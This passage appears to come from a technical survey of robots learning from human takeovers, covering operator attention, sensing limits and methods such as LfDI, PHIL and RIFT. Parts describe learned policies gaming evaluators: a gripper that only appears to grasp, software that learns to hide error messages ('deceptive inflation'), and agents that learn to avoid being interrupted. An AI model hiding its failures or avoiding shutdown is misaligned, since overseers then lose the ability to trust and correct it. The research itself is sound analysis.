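Attentive operators can also miss a fault because they are looking at something else. Zhou, Hong and Porfirio (2026), in *Attune*, tracked the eyes of 12 novices as each watched eight minutes of video of two robots working at the same time. The screen showed six camera views, three per robot, from the ceiling, the robot's head and its gripper. The robots did chores in a kitchen or living room, or searched a hallway for a missing person.

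People concentrated on a few of the six views, and different people favored different ones. To find out what drew their eyes from one robot to the other, the researchers calculated an attraction score for each kind of behavior:

$$\text{attraction}=\frac{\text{share of gaze shifts that arrive during the behavior}}{\text{share of time the behavior takes up}}.$$

If a robot spends 10% of its time grasping and 20% of the shifts toward the robot happen during grasping, grasping scores 2. Fine movements of the arm and gripper scored above 1, while driving and standing idle scored below 1.

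These habits make non-intervention stronger evidence about some behaviors than others. An operator who looks over when a robot grasps something will probably notice a bad grasp, but may not notice that the robot took a poor route to get there. Some participants realized afterward that they had stopped paying attention when a scene became predictable. One felt bored when a robot got stuck and became interested again only when it seemed to discover a new object. Stalled progress was the most common reason for takeovers in Teegavarapu and colleagues' data, but an operator with a second robot to watch may look away instead.

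Zhou and colleagues measured participants' gaze, not whether they detected faults, and gave them no controls. To keep participants engaged, the researchers told them to talk to the robots, which may have changed where they looked. Eight minutes is too short to learn much about vigilance over a working day.

### Learning from late takeovers

Sometimes the operator does notice the fault, but late. Zhu and colleagues designed Learning from Delayed Interventions (LfDI) for this situation. They assume that the operator adds up the cost of the robot's last $w$ steps and takes over when the total passes a threshold $\alpha$:

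$$\sum_{i=t-w}^{t} c^*(s_i,a_i)>\alpha.$$

Here $c^*$ is the operator's private measure of how bad an action is. A focused operator has a low $\alpha$ and steps in promptly, while a distracted one has a high $\alpha$ and lets more cost build up. After a takeover, the operator reports $\alpha$ on a four-level scale:

| Level | What had happened by the time of the takeover |
|---|---|
| 1 | A minor mistake, such as a slight slowdown |
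| 2 | A significant mistake, such as one that would cause a crash within 10 steps |
| 3 | A critical state in which only immediate action could prevent failure |
| 4 | The car had crashed, or the operator could no longer prevent failure |

LfDI uses these levels to choose which driving segments to compare. A segment that ended in a takeover must have had a cost above $\alpha$, and a quiet segment under the same or a lower threshold must have had a cost below it. So if the operator takes over at level 2, LfDI ranks that segment as worse than any quiet segment at level 1 or 2. It doesn't compare that segment with quiet segments at level 3, because a distracted operator might have let something worse go by.

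Training then looks for a cost function $c$ that agrees with these comparisons. If $C_i$ is the total learned cost of the takeover segment and $C_j$ that of the quiet one, the model gives the correct ordering a probability of

$$P(i>j)=\frac{e^{C_i}}{e^{C_i}+e^{C_j}},$$

and the preference loss is $-\ln P(i>j)$. With totals of 3 and 2, the probability is 0.73 and the loss 0.31. Raising the first total to 5 reduces the loss to 0.05.

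LfDI doesn't have to label every step before a takeover as bad, because its loss depends only on totals. Suppose a car cruises in its lane for 20 steps and then drifts for 10 before the operator brakes. Cruising also appears in many quiet segments, so raising its cost would raise both totals and achieve little. Training reduces the loss by raising the cost of drifting instead.

LfDI also adds random noise to the operator's actions and trains the cost function to output the size of that noise, which keeps the learned costs realistic. It trains the policy to imitate the operator where there are human actions and to choose low-cost actions everywhere.

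Zhu and colleagues tested the method in three driving simulations with human operators. A run counted as a failure if the car crashed, left the road or drove on the wrong side:

| Task and measure | HG-DAgger | EIL | LfDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, distance traveled | 510 | 130 | 928 |
| Highway, failure rate | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.34 |
| Roundabout, completion rate | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Roundabout, failure rate | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
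| Intersection, completion rate | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Intersection, failure rate | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.40 |

On the highway, EIL drove fastest and failed on every run. The researchers attribute this to late takeovers, which led EIL to treat dangerous driving as good enough. Takeovers presumably came late on the roundabout too, but there EIL failed somewhat less often than HG-DAgger and completed the task equally often. Without the noise-based loss, LfDI also drove very fast on the highway and failed on 99% of runs. EIL's highway failures may therefore come partly from having too little to constrain its costs, as well as from misreading non-intervention.

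LfDI's advantage on the highway also took a lot of human effort, since operators intervened more than 2,200 times. The advantage also depended on accurate reports of delay. When the researchers replaced the operator's report with the threshold they had asked the operator to use, the failure rate rose from 0.34 to 0.58.

In another test, the researchers trained HG-DAgger to control a simulated humanoid, using equal amounts of data from a simulated expert who intervened with a low, average or high delay. The average reward fell from 4,165 with low delay to 3,714 with average delay and 3,343 with high delay. Since HG-DAgger trains only on what the operator did, the late corrections themselves must have been worse training data.

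LfDI works better when operators are slow to react than when they aren't watching. It can infer that a quiet segment cost less than $\alpha$ only if the operator was keeping track of the cost. Operators also report their delay after a takeover, so a fault they never noticed goes unreported. Honest reporting may be hard when someone could be to blame. The operator in Tempe told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet had recorded no interaction. To cover some of what operators miss, Zhu and colleagues added unsupervised runs and automatically labeled those that ended in failure as level 4. Without these runs, the highway failure rate was 0.50. Like the outcome labels in RECAP, this method catches faults that lead to failure but not near misses.

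### Checking and restoring attention

Telling operators to concentrate doesn't seem to help. Mackworth found that urging people to be especially attentive didn't affect the decline, but a phone call, a half-hour break or feedback on their performance could reduce or eliminate it.

In a 1958 experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, even a 30-second break every 5 minutes markedly reduced the decline in vigilance. Much of the decline in Mackworth's study came in the first half hour, so shifts of 20 or 30 minutes with short breaks make more sense than the 4.5 hours of continuous driving that Uber allowed. But the operator in Tempe had been driving for only about 45 minutes that evening, and shorter shifts would not have stopped her from watching television.

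Varying the operator's work may reduce complacency. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (*Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, 1996) found that people monitored automation better when the division of tasks between person and machine changed during the session. A robot operator could occasionally take control for a minute, which would also produce new demonstrations.

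The 1958 experiment also suggests a way to check attention. Participants pressed a button whenever a light flashed while they watched for targets on a clock-like display. On average, they spotted targets best when they responded quickly to the light. An engineer could use similar prompts and give less weight to periods without intervention around slow responses. But someone can respond promptly to a signal without watching the robot. The Tempe operator, for example, reacted to the disengagement alert within seconds. A better check would ask about something visible only in the robot's workspace, such as which gear the arm had just placed.

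Gaze tracking is better evidence that someone was not watching than that they were, because people can daydream while looking at the robot. Dai, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Worker Attention Lapses in Human-Robot Interaction*, tested four simple detectors on two recordings of one person assembling dummy phones with a robot arm. In the recording with more distractions, the best detector, which measured how long the eyes were closed, found 37% of the distracted periods, and 36% of its alarms were correct. In the other recording, none of its alarms were correct. The sample is tiny, but it gives no reason to trust a system that infers attention from blinks or head movements.

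It is much easier to tell that someone has looked away from the road for several seconds. After the crash, Uber installed cameras that detect this, alert the operator at once and send a report to a supervisor. It also put a second operator back in each car, a position it had removed about five months before the crash.

Researchers can measure the detection probability by planting faults, such as by occasionally showing remote operators a recorded fault in the video feed. If an operator responds to 15 of 50 planted faults, the estimated detection probability is 0.3, with a standard error of about 0.06, which rules out an assumed 0.9. The planted faults have to resemble real ones in visibility and severity, and they may also change the operator's behavior. In a 1969 experiment, people reported a larger share of the targets when targets were more common, but also made more false reports. Operators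 who know that tests are coming will probably watch more closely, so an estimate from a week of testing may be too high for weeks without it.

Engineers can also discard the stretches when nobody was watching. Suppose an operator looks away 34% of the time, as in Tempe, catches 90% of faults while looking and none otherwise, and 2% of stretches contain a fault. About 0.8% of the stretches without an intervention are then faulty. Keeping only those when the operator was looking lowers the share to 0.2% but discards about a third of the data.

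The discarded third won't be a random sample, though. If operators look away mostly when a robot is driving around or doing something predictable, removing those stretches leaves less routine behavior to learn from. For methods that imitate the robot's own actions, this could bring back the forgetting that Mandlekar and colleagues wanted to prevent. It may be better to keep the unattended stretches, remove their "good enough" label, and judge them by whether the task succeeded.

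## Whether the operator could see the fault

An operator who never looks away still sees only what the cameras and displays show. Suppose that at 6:30 the gear arm presses a gear onto its shaft with three times the force it needs. On the video feed, the gear slides down and stops, just as it did after a gentle press a minute earlier. The operator is watching, has strict standards and time to act, but has no reason to take over.

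Force is one of several things a remote operator may lack:

| Missing information | A fault it can hide in the gear task | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Contact force | The arm presses a gear on too hard | A force sensor in the wrist |
| Slip | The gear creeps down between the fingers | Touch sensors in the fingertips |
| Heat | A motor strains against a jam | A temperature reading |
| Depth | The gripper closes just in front of the gear | A second camera angle |
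| Areas outside the picture | The arm's elbow knocks over a tray | A wider view |
| Exact timing | The arm overshoots before the delayed video shows it | A faster connection |
| The robot's next action | The arm is about to let go too early | A preview of its plan |
| Later damage | A hairline crack spreads over the following week | An inspection |

### What delay and missing touch do to operators

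Experiments on these limits mostly measure how well people control a robot, not how many of its faults they notice, so they are indirect evidence about non-intervention.

Delay is the best-studied limit. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Effects of Network Quality of Service* (2026) cites earlier work on remote surgery in which delays of up to 100 milliseconds generally did no harm, while delays above 300 milliseconds led to more errors and longer operations. In *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026), the Maniformer team, which collects robot training data on a large scale, also recommends staying below about 100 milliseconds and warns that a smoothing filter can take less than a millisecond to compute but still add more than 200 milliseconds of lag.

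Longer delays don't always cause failure. In simulated trials, *TEAR* (2026) found that delay mainly made successful attempts slower, whereas severe packet loss also made success less likely. In *Remote Teleoperation of Endovascular Robots* (2026), three operators steered a guidewire to its target in 53 of 54 attempts, and the one failure was a robot malfunction. The median one-way video delay was over half a second on the slowest connection.

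People can compensate for delay by slowing down. Participants in *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025) drove a mobile robot more slowly as the delay grew, though they still became less accurate. Someone supervising an autonomous policy can't do this, because the policy sets the pace. Studies of direct control may therefore understate how much delay harms supervision.

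Delay also affects the pre-takeover window. The longest median delays in the guidewire study were 0.52 seconds for video and 0.39 seconds for commands. A connection with both would delay every takeover by 0.9 seconds, or about 7 steps at the speed of Liu and colleagues' robot. Their 15-step window would then leave the first 7 steps of a typical mistake labeled as ordinary robot behavior.

Losing fingertip feedback has a large effect even on people who can still feel overall forces. In *The Missing Touch* (Kota, Reardon and Colgate, 2026), 12 people used a robot finger to press one of two hidden buttons 1 cm apart. The controls always conveyed the force of contact, but only some trials also reproduced the pattern of contact on the operator's fingertip. Without that pattern, people often overshot or pressed in one place after another until they hit the right button. In a second task, 10 people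 rolled a hidden peg, and without fingertip feedback they often slipped off it or missed it. In *The N2D Haptic Glove* (2026), 16 participants tried to match target forces, and their median error was largest without touch feedback.

If people can't tell how hard they press with their own hands, they will hardly be better at judging how hard a robot presses. The task's outcome may not reveal it either. Maniformer compared stiff position control with a softer kind that yields to contact. Stiff control still succeeded in 80–87% of trials, although its peak forces were roughly two to three times as high. Many of those successes must have involved forces that would look the same as gentler ones in a success label or a video.

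The operator can also see more than the robot. In another of the team's experiments, a policy choosing which arm to use did no better than chance when its training data lacked the visual cue the operator had relied on. After training on demonstrations that included the search for that cue, it chose correctly every time. An operator standing beside the robot may similarly take over because of something outside the robot's cameras. The policy then can't learn when a takeover is needed, because situations that need one look the same to it as situations that don't.

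### Why more data don't help

An operator whose attention lapses misses a fault on some runs but catches it on others. If the video feed doesn't show the fault, every operator using that feed misses it on every run, so pooling their logs doesn't help.

More data then make an engineer surer of a wrong answer. Suppose a certain way of pressing gears on has a 10% chance of being harmful, and the engineer assumes that the operator would stop half of the presses if it were. After $n$ presses without a takeover, the engineer's odds that it is harmful are

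$$\frac{0.1}{0.9}\times 0.5^{\,n}.$$

After ten presses, the estimated chance of harm is about 0.01%. If the operator can't see the harm, it should still be 10%.

Training can also make invisible faults more common. Suppose the arm presses gears on gently, crookedly or too hard, each a third of the time, and the operator stops only the crooked presses. If a method removes the crooked presses and copies the rest, the takeover rate falls from one third to zero, but the share of presses that are too hard rises from one third to one half.

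Faults that depend on the camera angle are easier to deal with than faults involving force or heat, which moving a camera doesn't reveal. If engineers move the cameras between sessions, a gap hidden from one angle will show from another, and the operator will catch the fault at least some of the time.

### The gripper that only seemed to hold an object

A simulated robot hand provided an early example of a policy learning from a misleading view. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots without a hand-written reward. A person watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and chose the better clip in each pair. Software fitted a reward function to those choices, and the robot learned by trial and error to maximize it.

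OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post announcing this work, describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects. Instead, it learned to place its gripper between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to grasp it. The flat image gave the evaluators too little information about depth. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made distances easier to judge.

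These evaluators were paying attention and giving explicit judgments, so the software's interpretation of inaction did not cause the failure. An operator who had a takeover button and saw the same picture would presumably have let the robot continue. Fixing the problem also required someone to notice the trick, which the evaluators' choices alone could not have revealed.

Christiano and colleagues acknowledged a similar limit when they prepared their other robot tasks. The standard versions penalize large torques (strong twisting forces at the joints). They removed that penalty because a human supervisor can't see torques. This made the comparison with human feedback fairer, but an engineer who cares about wear on a real robot would have to put such a penalty back.

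### Learning from an evaluator with a partial view

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out mathematically what a learner picks up from an evaluator who sees only part of what happened. Let $x$ be a complete run, $G(x)$ its true value and $o(x)$ what the evaluator sees of it. The evaluator believes that run $x'$ took place with probability $B(x'\mid o(x))$. The run then appears to be worth

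$$G_{\text{obs}}(x)=\sum_{x'}B(x'\mid o(x))\,G(x').$$

If the learning software assumes that the evaluator saw everything, it will favor policies with high apparent value, even with unlimited data.

One of the paper's examples is a program that installs software while an evaluator reads the log. Installing a driver is worth 1. The program can stop there or try to install a second package, which works half the time. Success adds 10 and failure subtracts 5. The program can also suppress error messages, and a hidden failure subtracts 1 more than a reported one.

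When the log mentions only the driver, the evaluator considers it equally likely that the program stopped or that it hid a failure. Those outcomes are worth 1 and −5, so the log looks like −2. The three sensible policies compare as follows:

| Policy | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| Install the driver and stop | 1 | −2 |
| Try the second package and report errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try the second package and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 |

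The program therefore learns to hide its errors. To prevent this, the evaluator would have to estimate the chance of a hidden failure at more than five in six.

Lang and colleagues call it deceptive inflation when a policy looks better than the truly best one because it leads the evaluator to overestimate it more. This doesn't require any intent to deceive. The opposite problem, overjustification, occurs when a policy gives up real value to avoid being underestimated. They prove that if the learned policy looks best but isn't, and the truly best policy doesn't look equally good, the learned policy must show at least one of these problems. The proof assumes that each state always produces the same observation.

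Their theorem concerns comparisons between runs, but similar reasoning applies to takeovers. Suppose pressing a gear on too hard does 10 units of harm, a takeover would prevent it, and taking over requires 2 units of effort from the operator, who can't tell hard presses from gentle ones. If the operator believes one press in ten is too hard, the expected harm is 1, so they let every press go ahead, even if all of them are too hard. If they believe three in ten are, the expected harm is 3, so they stop every press, including the gentle ones. A robot that receives a penalty for each takeover might then learn a slower insertion that looks safer on camera, whether or not it is safer.

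Knowing exactly what the evaluator sees and believes doesn't always solve the problem. A change $\Delta G$ in the values of runs leaves every judgment the same if

$$\sum_x B(x\mid o)\,\Delta G(x)=0 \quad\text{for every observation } o.$$

In the software example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the program suppressed error messages. If the evaluator considers the two cases equally likely, adding 20 to the value of one and subtracting 20 from the other doesn't change the feedback. A learner could therefore settle on values that strongly favor suppressing errors, and more feedback of this kind would not correct it.

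In four small tests, software that took the evaluator's partial view into account found the best policy three times, while ordinary learning never did. The paper attributes one of the three successes to luck, because the feedback did not settle which policy was best.

### Showing the operator where the robot is heading

The software already has some of the information the operator is missing, such as what the robot is about to do, and can easily show it.

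*Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) tests a method called PPL in simulated driving and two simulated arm tasks. PPL forecasts the next 10 steps, assuming the robot keeps repeating its current action. In the driving task, the forecast covers one second and appears as a dotted path on the screen. If the path leads to a crash, the operator can take over before the car gets there.

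An early takeover leaves a gap in the data, since the car never reaches the dangerous states. PPL fills it by applying the operator's choice to the first $L$ states of the forecast. If $a_H$ is the human's action, $a_R$ the robot's and $\tilde s_i$ a forecast state, training reduces

$$-\ln\sigma\big(\beta\ln\pi(a_H\mid\tilde s_i)-\beta\ln\pi(a_R\mid\tilde s_i)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability and $\beta$ sets how sharply the two actions compete. The loss shrinks as the human's action becomes more likely relative to the robot's. PPL also imitates the human's actions in the states where they occurred.

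Suppose the operator steers gently left 20 meters before a parked van. PPL also teaches the car to prefer that gentle turn over driving straight at 18, 16, 14 and 12 meters. At 3 meters, the same preference would be wrong because the car would need to brake hard. A larger $L$ therefore covers more of the dangerous states but makes the labels less accurate. Cai and colleagues prove a bound on performance that includes both effects, and $L=4$ worked best in their driving tests.

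Five university students took part in the human experiments. In the driving task, PPL's car completed 76% of its test runs after 10,000 training steps, 2,900 of them under human control. After the same number of steps, PVP reached 46%, IWR 23% and EIL 1%. In tests with an automated expert, leaving out the preference loss cut PPL's success rate from 81% to 42%. The expert used the same forecasts to decide when to take over for every method, so those tests measure the value of the extra labels, not the value of showing a person a forecast.

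The forecast itself can be wrong. Cai and colleagues also built a version that forecasts without a simulator and assumes that all other traffic stands still. It did nearly as well in their tests, with 78% success, but its display can show a clear path just as another car pulls out. PPL gives no label to steps without a takeover, so a fault the forecast misses goes uncorrected but doesn't count as approved.

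### Recording acceptance when the operator lets go

In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) brought previews to a real robot arm. Their system, PHIL, uses a headset to show the gripper's planned path overlaid on the workspace. Two colored trails show where the fingertips will go and whether the gripper will be open. Each plan covers 30 actions, or 1.5 seconds, and the policy makes a new one every 10 actions.

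The operator takes over by holding a trigger. Meanwhile the policy keeps planning and the headset keeps showing its plans, but the robot doesn't carry them out. When the operator releases the trigger, PHIL records the latest plan as accepted and the earlier ones as rejected. It pairs each rejected plan with the 30 actions the robot carried out from that moment, and trains the policy to favor those actions.

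Letting go is much better evidence of acceptance than an ordinary period without intervention, because the operator sees a specific plan and responds to it. But the operator may have little time to look at the plan that PHIL records as accepted. Suppose a takeover lasts 45 steps and starts just as the policy makes a plan. New plans then appear at steps 10, 20, 30 and 40. PHIL records the last one as accepted, although the operator had only a quarter of a second to look at it. They may well have decided to let go because of the plan at step 30, which PHIL records as rejected.

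PHIL also pairs the plan from step 30 with the actions from steps 30 to 59. The policy produced the last 15 of those actions, 10 of them from a plan that appeared after the operator had let go. To that extent, PHIL still treats non-intervention as approval.

Across all tasks and amounts of training data, PHIL raised average success from HG-DAgger's 44.0% to 70.3% with one kind of policy, and from 57.8% to 76.9% with a large pretrained one. Those comparisons changed both the display and the training method. A further experiment separated them, using five episodes of corrections and 25 test runs for each result:

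| Success rate | HG-DAgger, no preview | HG-DAgger, preview | PHIL training, no preview | PHIL training, preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up a banana | 56% | 56% | 48% | 56% |
| Folding a towel | 48% | 40% | 36% | 68% |
| Putting a carrot in a pot | 24% | 28% | 24% | 52% |
| Putting a lemon in a drawer | 20% | 36% | 16% | 40% |

The preview alone raised HG-DAgger's average only from 37% to 40%. PHIL's training method helped only when combined with the preview. Mixing both kinds of corrections raised HG-DAgger's average to 52%, close to PHIL's best of 54%, but lowered PHIL's to 12%. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the benefit of mixing depends on the training method. A method that fails so badly when some corrections come late could be hard to use with ordinary operators, who won't always anticipate a mistake.

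Previews most clearly improved how the robot moved. In 120 successful episodes, policies trained with HG-DAgger on late corrections made 214 unnecessary recovery movements, such as backing away when nothing was wrong, while policies trained on early corrections made 21. This fits Spencer and colleagues' earlier finding that training mostly on recoveries made their car weave.

Neither PPL's tests nor PHIL's measured how many more faults people notice with a preview. PHIL's display shows only the gripper's planned position, angle and opening, not force, slip or what the object will do. For an arm that follows position commands, the plan for a hard press may differ from the plan for a gentle one only by ending a few millimeters lower, inside the solid part the gear rests on. An operator could easily miss that in a headset and would then explicitly accept a plan that damages the gear by releasing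 the trigger.

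## Whether a robot that avoids takeovers behaves well

A gear-assembly arm that holds a gear above its shaft and never lowers it won't scrape the board, jam the gear or knock another one loose. If the operator intervenes only for those faults, the arm will never cause a takeover, even though it never assembles anything. This can happen even when the operator is alert, has firm standards and has a perfect view. Avoiding takeovers and doing the task are different goals, and how much they differ depends on which behaviors the operator interrupts.

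### The geometry of avoiding takeovers

Pronovost and colleagues describe a policy by where it spends its time. Its visitation distribution is

$$\mu^\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,P(s_t=s,\,a_t=a\mid\pi),$$

the share of time the robot spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, with later steps counting for less. The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the shares add up to one. If the operator takes over with probability $\phi(s,a)$, the policy's takeover rate is

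$$F(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}\mu^\pi(s,a)\,\phi(s,a).$$

Suppose the gear arm spends 60% of its time carrying gears, 30% lowering them and 10% scraping the board, and the operator takes over on 0%, 1% and 20% of those steps respectively. The takeover rate is $0.3\times0.01+0.1\times0.2=0.023$. A policy that spends 65% of its time carrying, 30% lowering and 5% scraping has a rate of 0.013. A policy that spends the average of these two policies' times on each activity has a rate of 0.018, the average of their rates. The rate is linear in the visitation distribution because the operator's takeover probabilities are fixed weights.

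Some distributions are impossible because the time spent in each state has to match the time flowing into it. The arm can't lower gears it never carried to a shaft, for example. With a finite number of states and actions, these matching requirements are linear, and the distributions that meet them form a polytope, a flat-sided solid like a cube but usually with many more dimensions. A linear quantity reaches its minimum over a polytope on a face, which can be a corner, an edge, a whole side or, if the quantity is constant, the entire polytope. The policies with the fewest takeovers therefore make up a face, which may hold one policy or infinitely many.

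The smallest example has one decision. The arm is holding a gear above a shaft and can lower it or wait. If it lowers the gear with probability $p$, the polytope is the line from $p=0$ to $p=1$, and the takeover rate is $p\,\phi_{\text{lower}}+(1-p)\,\phi_{\text{wait}}$. Three operators give three different faces:

| Operator | Takeover chance when lowering | Takeover chance when waiting | Policies with the fewest takeovers |
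|---|---|---|---|
| Stops stalling | 0 | 0.2 | Always lower |
| Stops neither | 0 | 0 | Every value of $p$ |
| Sometimes stops lowering | 0.05 | 0 | Always wait |

Takeovers are informative to the extent that the policies that avoid them also do the task. It isn't enough that few policies avoid them. With the operator who sometimes stops the robot from lowering the gear, only one policy avoids takeovers, and that policy never inserts a gear.

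Tolerance enlarges the set of policies that avoid takeovers altogether. Luo and colleagues prove that any policy that goes uninterrupted under a strict operator also does so under a more lenient one. (Their lemma states that the set's size decreases with tolerance, but the proof derives the opposite.)

When a face holds many policies, a learner has to choose among them. RLIF, which penalizes each takeover and treats every other step as neutral, leaves the choice to chance details of training. No tie-breaking rule based on takeovers alone works for every task. Under the operator who stops neither action, one task might require the arm to insert the gear and another might require it to hold the gear still for an inspection. The takeovers are the same in both, so any such rule picks the same policy for both tasks and fails at least one of them. Pronovost and colleagues call this result "No Universal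 Selector".

This geometry assumes that the chance of a takeover depends only on the current state and action, which isn't true of operators who respond to stalled progress.

### Staying close to a prior policy

Choosing well within a face takes information from somewhere other than the takeovers. A robot under supervision usually already has a policy, which may come from demonstrations, simulation or hand-written rules, and Pronovost and colleagues use that. Their method, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), looks for the policy that maximizes

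$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\Big(-\phi(s_t,a_t)-\omega\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(s_t)\big]\Big)\right].$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the prior policy, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the new action probabilities are from the prior's, and $\omega$ weights the penalty for that difference. With $\omega=0$, this is RLIF's objective. With a very small positive $\omega$, the best policy lies close to the takeover-minimizing face, near the point on it that departs least from the prior.

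For a single decision, the solution multiplies each of the prior's probabilities by $e^{-\phi/\omega}$ and rescales them to add up to one. Suppose the prior lowers the gear 70% of the time and $\omega=0.1$. Under the operator who stops stalling, RIFT raises that to 95%. Under the operator who stops neither action, RIFT leaves it at 70%, whereas RLIF could give any probability. Under the operator who sometimes stops lowering, RIFT reduces it to 59%, or to 1.5% if $\omega=0.01$.

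RIFT guarantees that its best policy has no more takeovers than the prior. Its objective penalizes departures from the prior, and the prior itself incurs no penalty, so a policy that does better on the whole objective must reduce takeovers by at least enough to offset its penalty. The guarantee doesn't cover task performance. For the last operator, with $\omega=0.1$, the takeover rate drops from 0.035 to 0.029 while the arm inserts fewer gears.

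The paper's first version, *Robust Intervention Learning from Emergency Stop Interventions*, has a condition for when the penalties should also help with the task. To a first approximation, adding a small penalty for takeovers moves the robot's policy $\hat\pi$ toward the expert's policy $\pi^*$ if

$$\sum_{s,a}\phi(s,a)\big(\mu^{\hat\pi}(s,a)-\mu^{\pi^*}(s,a)\big)>0.$$

This means the operator would interrupt the robot more often than they would interrupt the expert. The operator who sometimes stops the gear from being lowered fails the test, because an expert who always lowers the gear would cause 0.05 takeovers per decision, while the robot causes 0.035. The condition applies to small changes in the penalty and doesn't imply that training will end at the expert's policy.

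### Landing or staying in the air

Pronovost and colleagues ran their main experiments in Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a craft fires its engines to land gently on a pad. The operator was a program that could only stop a run, not show the craft what to do instead.

In one set of tests, the researchers recorded an expert policy and marked off regions it never entered, such as fast descent near the ground. The program stopped the craft whenever it entered one. The expert's landings therefore caused no takeovers, but neither did staying high above the pad. RLIF learned to avoid takeovers by staying away from the ground instead of landing, and its behavior varied a lot between training runs. RIFT also learned to avoid takeovers, but it did so by landing.

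The researchers then moved the boundary so that the program also stopped some of the expert's own descents, and finally extended the marked region to cover the expert's whole range of speeds. RLIF again stayed away from the ground. RIFT landed, more slowly than either the expert or its prior policy. It sometimes circled back for a second attempt, which neither the expert nor the prior policy had ever done.

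Other tests used an operator that compared each action with the best available one and intervened if the loss in value exceeded a threshold. The researchers chose thresholds of 5, 3 and 1 to represent low, medium and high informativeness, partly by checking how well RLIF did with each. RLIF's poor results in the low setting are therefore partly due to how the researchers defined that setting. This doesn't explain RIFT's gains there, since RIFT had the same takeovers to work with. The same comparison on Half Cheetah, a simulated running robot, showed a problem similar to the hovering lander's but less extreme. RLIF's robot bounced up and down and moved forward slowly, while RIFT's ran faster.

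To find out what careless supervision does, Pronovost and colleagues delayed the takeovers, left some out and added needless ones. The figures are success rates on Lunar Lander:

| Change to the simulated operator | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 62% | 99% |
| Takeovers 20 steps late | 35% | 99% |
| Takeovers 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
| Misses 80% of the steps it should stop | 31% | 99% |
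| Misses 99% of the steps it should stop | 20% | 95% |
| Needlessly stops 95% of good runs | 38% | 85% |
| Needlessly stops 99% of good runs | 59% | 61% |

Most of RLIF's results have a margin of error between 15 and 25 percentage points, so their variation within each test means little. The researchers write that RIFT kept a statistically significant lead even with extreme numbers of needless takeovers, but the claim doesn't hold for the last row, where the two methods are level.

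RIFT's impressive tolerance of missed takeovers follows from the kind of miss the test used. If the operator misses a share $m$ of bad steps at random, the average penalty shrinks from $\phi$ to $(1-m)\phi$. This scales every penalty by the same factor, so the face does not change. For RIFT, missing 99% of bad steps has the same effect as making $\omega$ a hundred times larger, and in separate tests it did nearly as well when $\omega$ varied over a tenfold to hundredfold range.

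Human lapses are correlated across steps. If they were independent, an operator who misses 99% of bad steps would still stop a fault that lasts 100 steps 63% of the time. But an operator looking at a phone misses all 100 steps, and one whose camera doesn't show the fault misses it on every run. The second case sets $\phi$ to zero for that fault and adds harmful policies to the face.

One of the marked-region tests comes closer to this situation. When the program monitored only the craft's horizontal motion, RIFT's failures were crashes into the ground, which the rule didn't cover.

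RIFT also depends on what its prior contributes. The researchers built a counterexample by training the prior on takeover penalties alone until it landed about half the time, roughly as often as the prior in one of their main tests. Fine-tuning from it did not meaningfully improve on RLIF, because the prior added no information beyond what the takeovers already provided. A randomly initialized prior made RIFT worse than RLIF, and an $\omega$ of 100 kept the policy so close to the prior that the policy didn't improve.

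The operators in all of these runs were simulated, built from an optimal policy or its recorded flights. Training on Lunar Lander took 2.5 million steps, which a person would need 93 hours to supervise at the speed of Liu and colleagues' gear arm.

### Three ways avoidance goes wrong

A falling takeover rate can hide at least three different problems, and the evidence for them is uneven.

The takeovers may contain too little information for training to favor good policies over useless ones that also avoid takeovers. The hovering lander is a clear example, since the expert's landings were never interrupted in the version with no overlap. The result comes from simulation, but the mechanism isn't specific to Lunar Lander, and I expect it wherever operators stop only dangerous behavior.

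Training may also shift the robot toward faults that operators miss, as when the gear arm presses crookedly less often but presses too hard more often. For takeovers, this shift has mostly been argued rather than demonstrated. RIFT's crashes show that fine-tuning can leave an unpenalized fault in place, but we can't tell from a crash whether it was inherited from the prior or encouraged by training. The best demonstration of such a shift is Christiano and colleagues' gripper, which learned to appear to hold an object, but its evaluators were choosing between clips rather than deciding when to take over.

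A robot learns to be too cautious when operators sometimes interrupt good behavior, so that doing the task properly leads to more takeovers than doing very little. The good policy is then not among those with the fewest takeovers. This happened in simulation in the lander tests where the program also stopped expert descents. The closest case with a human supervisor is HACO's car, which learned to stay parked when every takeover carried the same penalty, though the researchers tried that only once.

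The remedies also differ. Stricter takeovers help when there is too little information, but they can make an overcautious robot worse. Changing how strict takeovers are doesn't fix a fault the operator can't see.

### Learning that is unaffected by interruptions

Researchers worried about excessive caution for another reason before any of these methods existed. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong asked how to stop a learning robot repeatedly without teaching it to avoid being stopped. In their example, a warehouse robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and bring it in, so it gets no reward. The average reward for carrying drops to 0.5, and the robot learns to stay inside. The interruptions changed the task it was learning, even though it made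 no mistake outdoors.

Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behavior. If $I(s)$ is the chance that a stop signal takes effect in state $s$, $\pi^{\text{INT}}$ is what the robot does while interrupted, and $\theta$ is a cap on the probability, the robot follows

$$\theta I(s)\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a\mid s)+\big(1-\theta I(s)\big)\,\pi(a\mid s).$$

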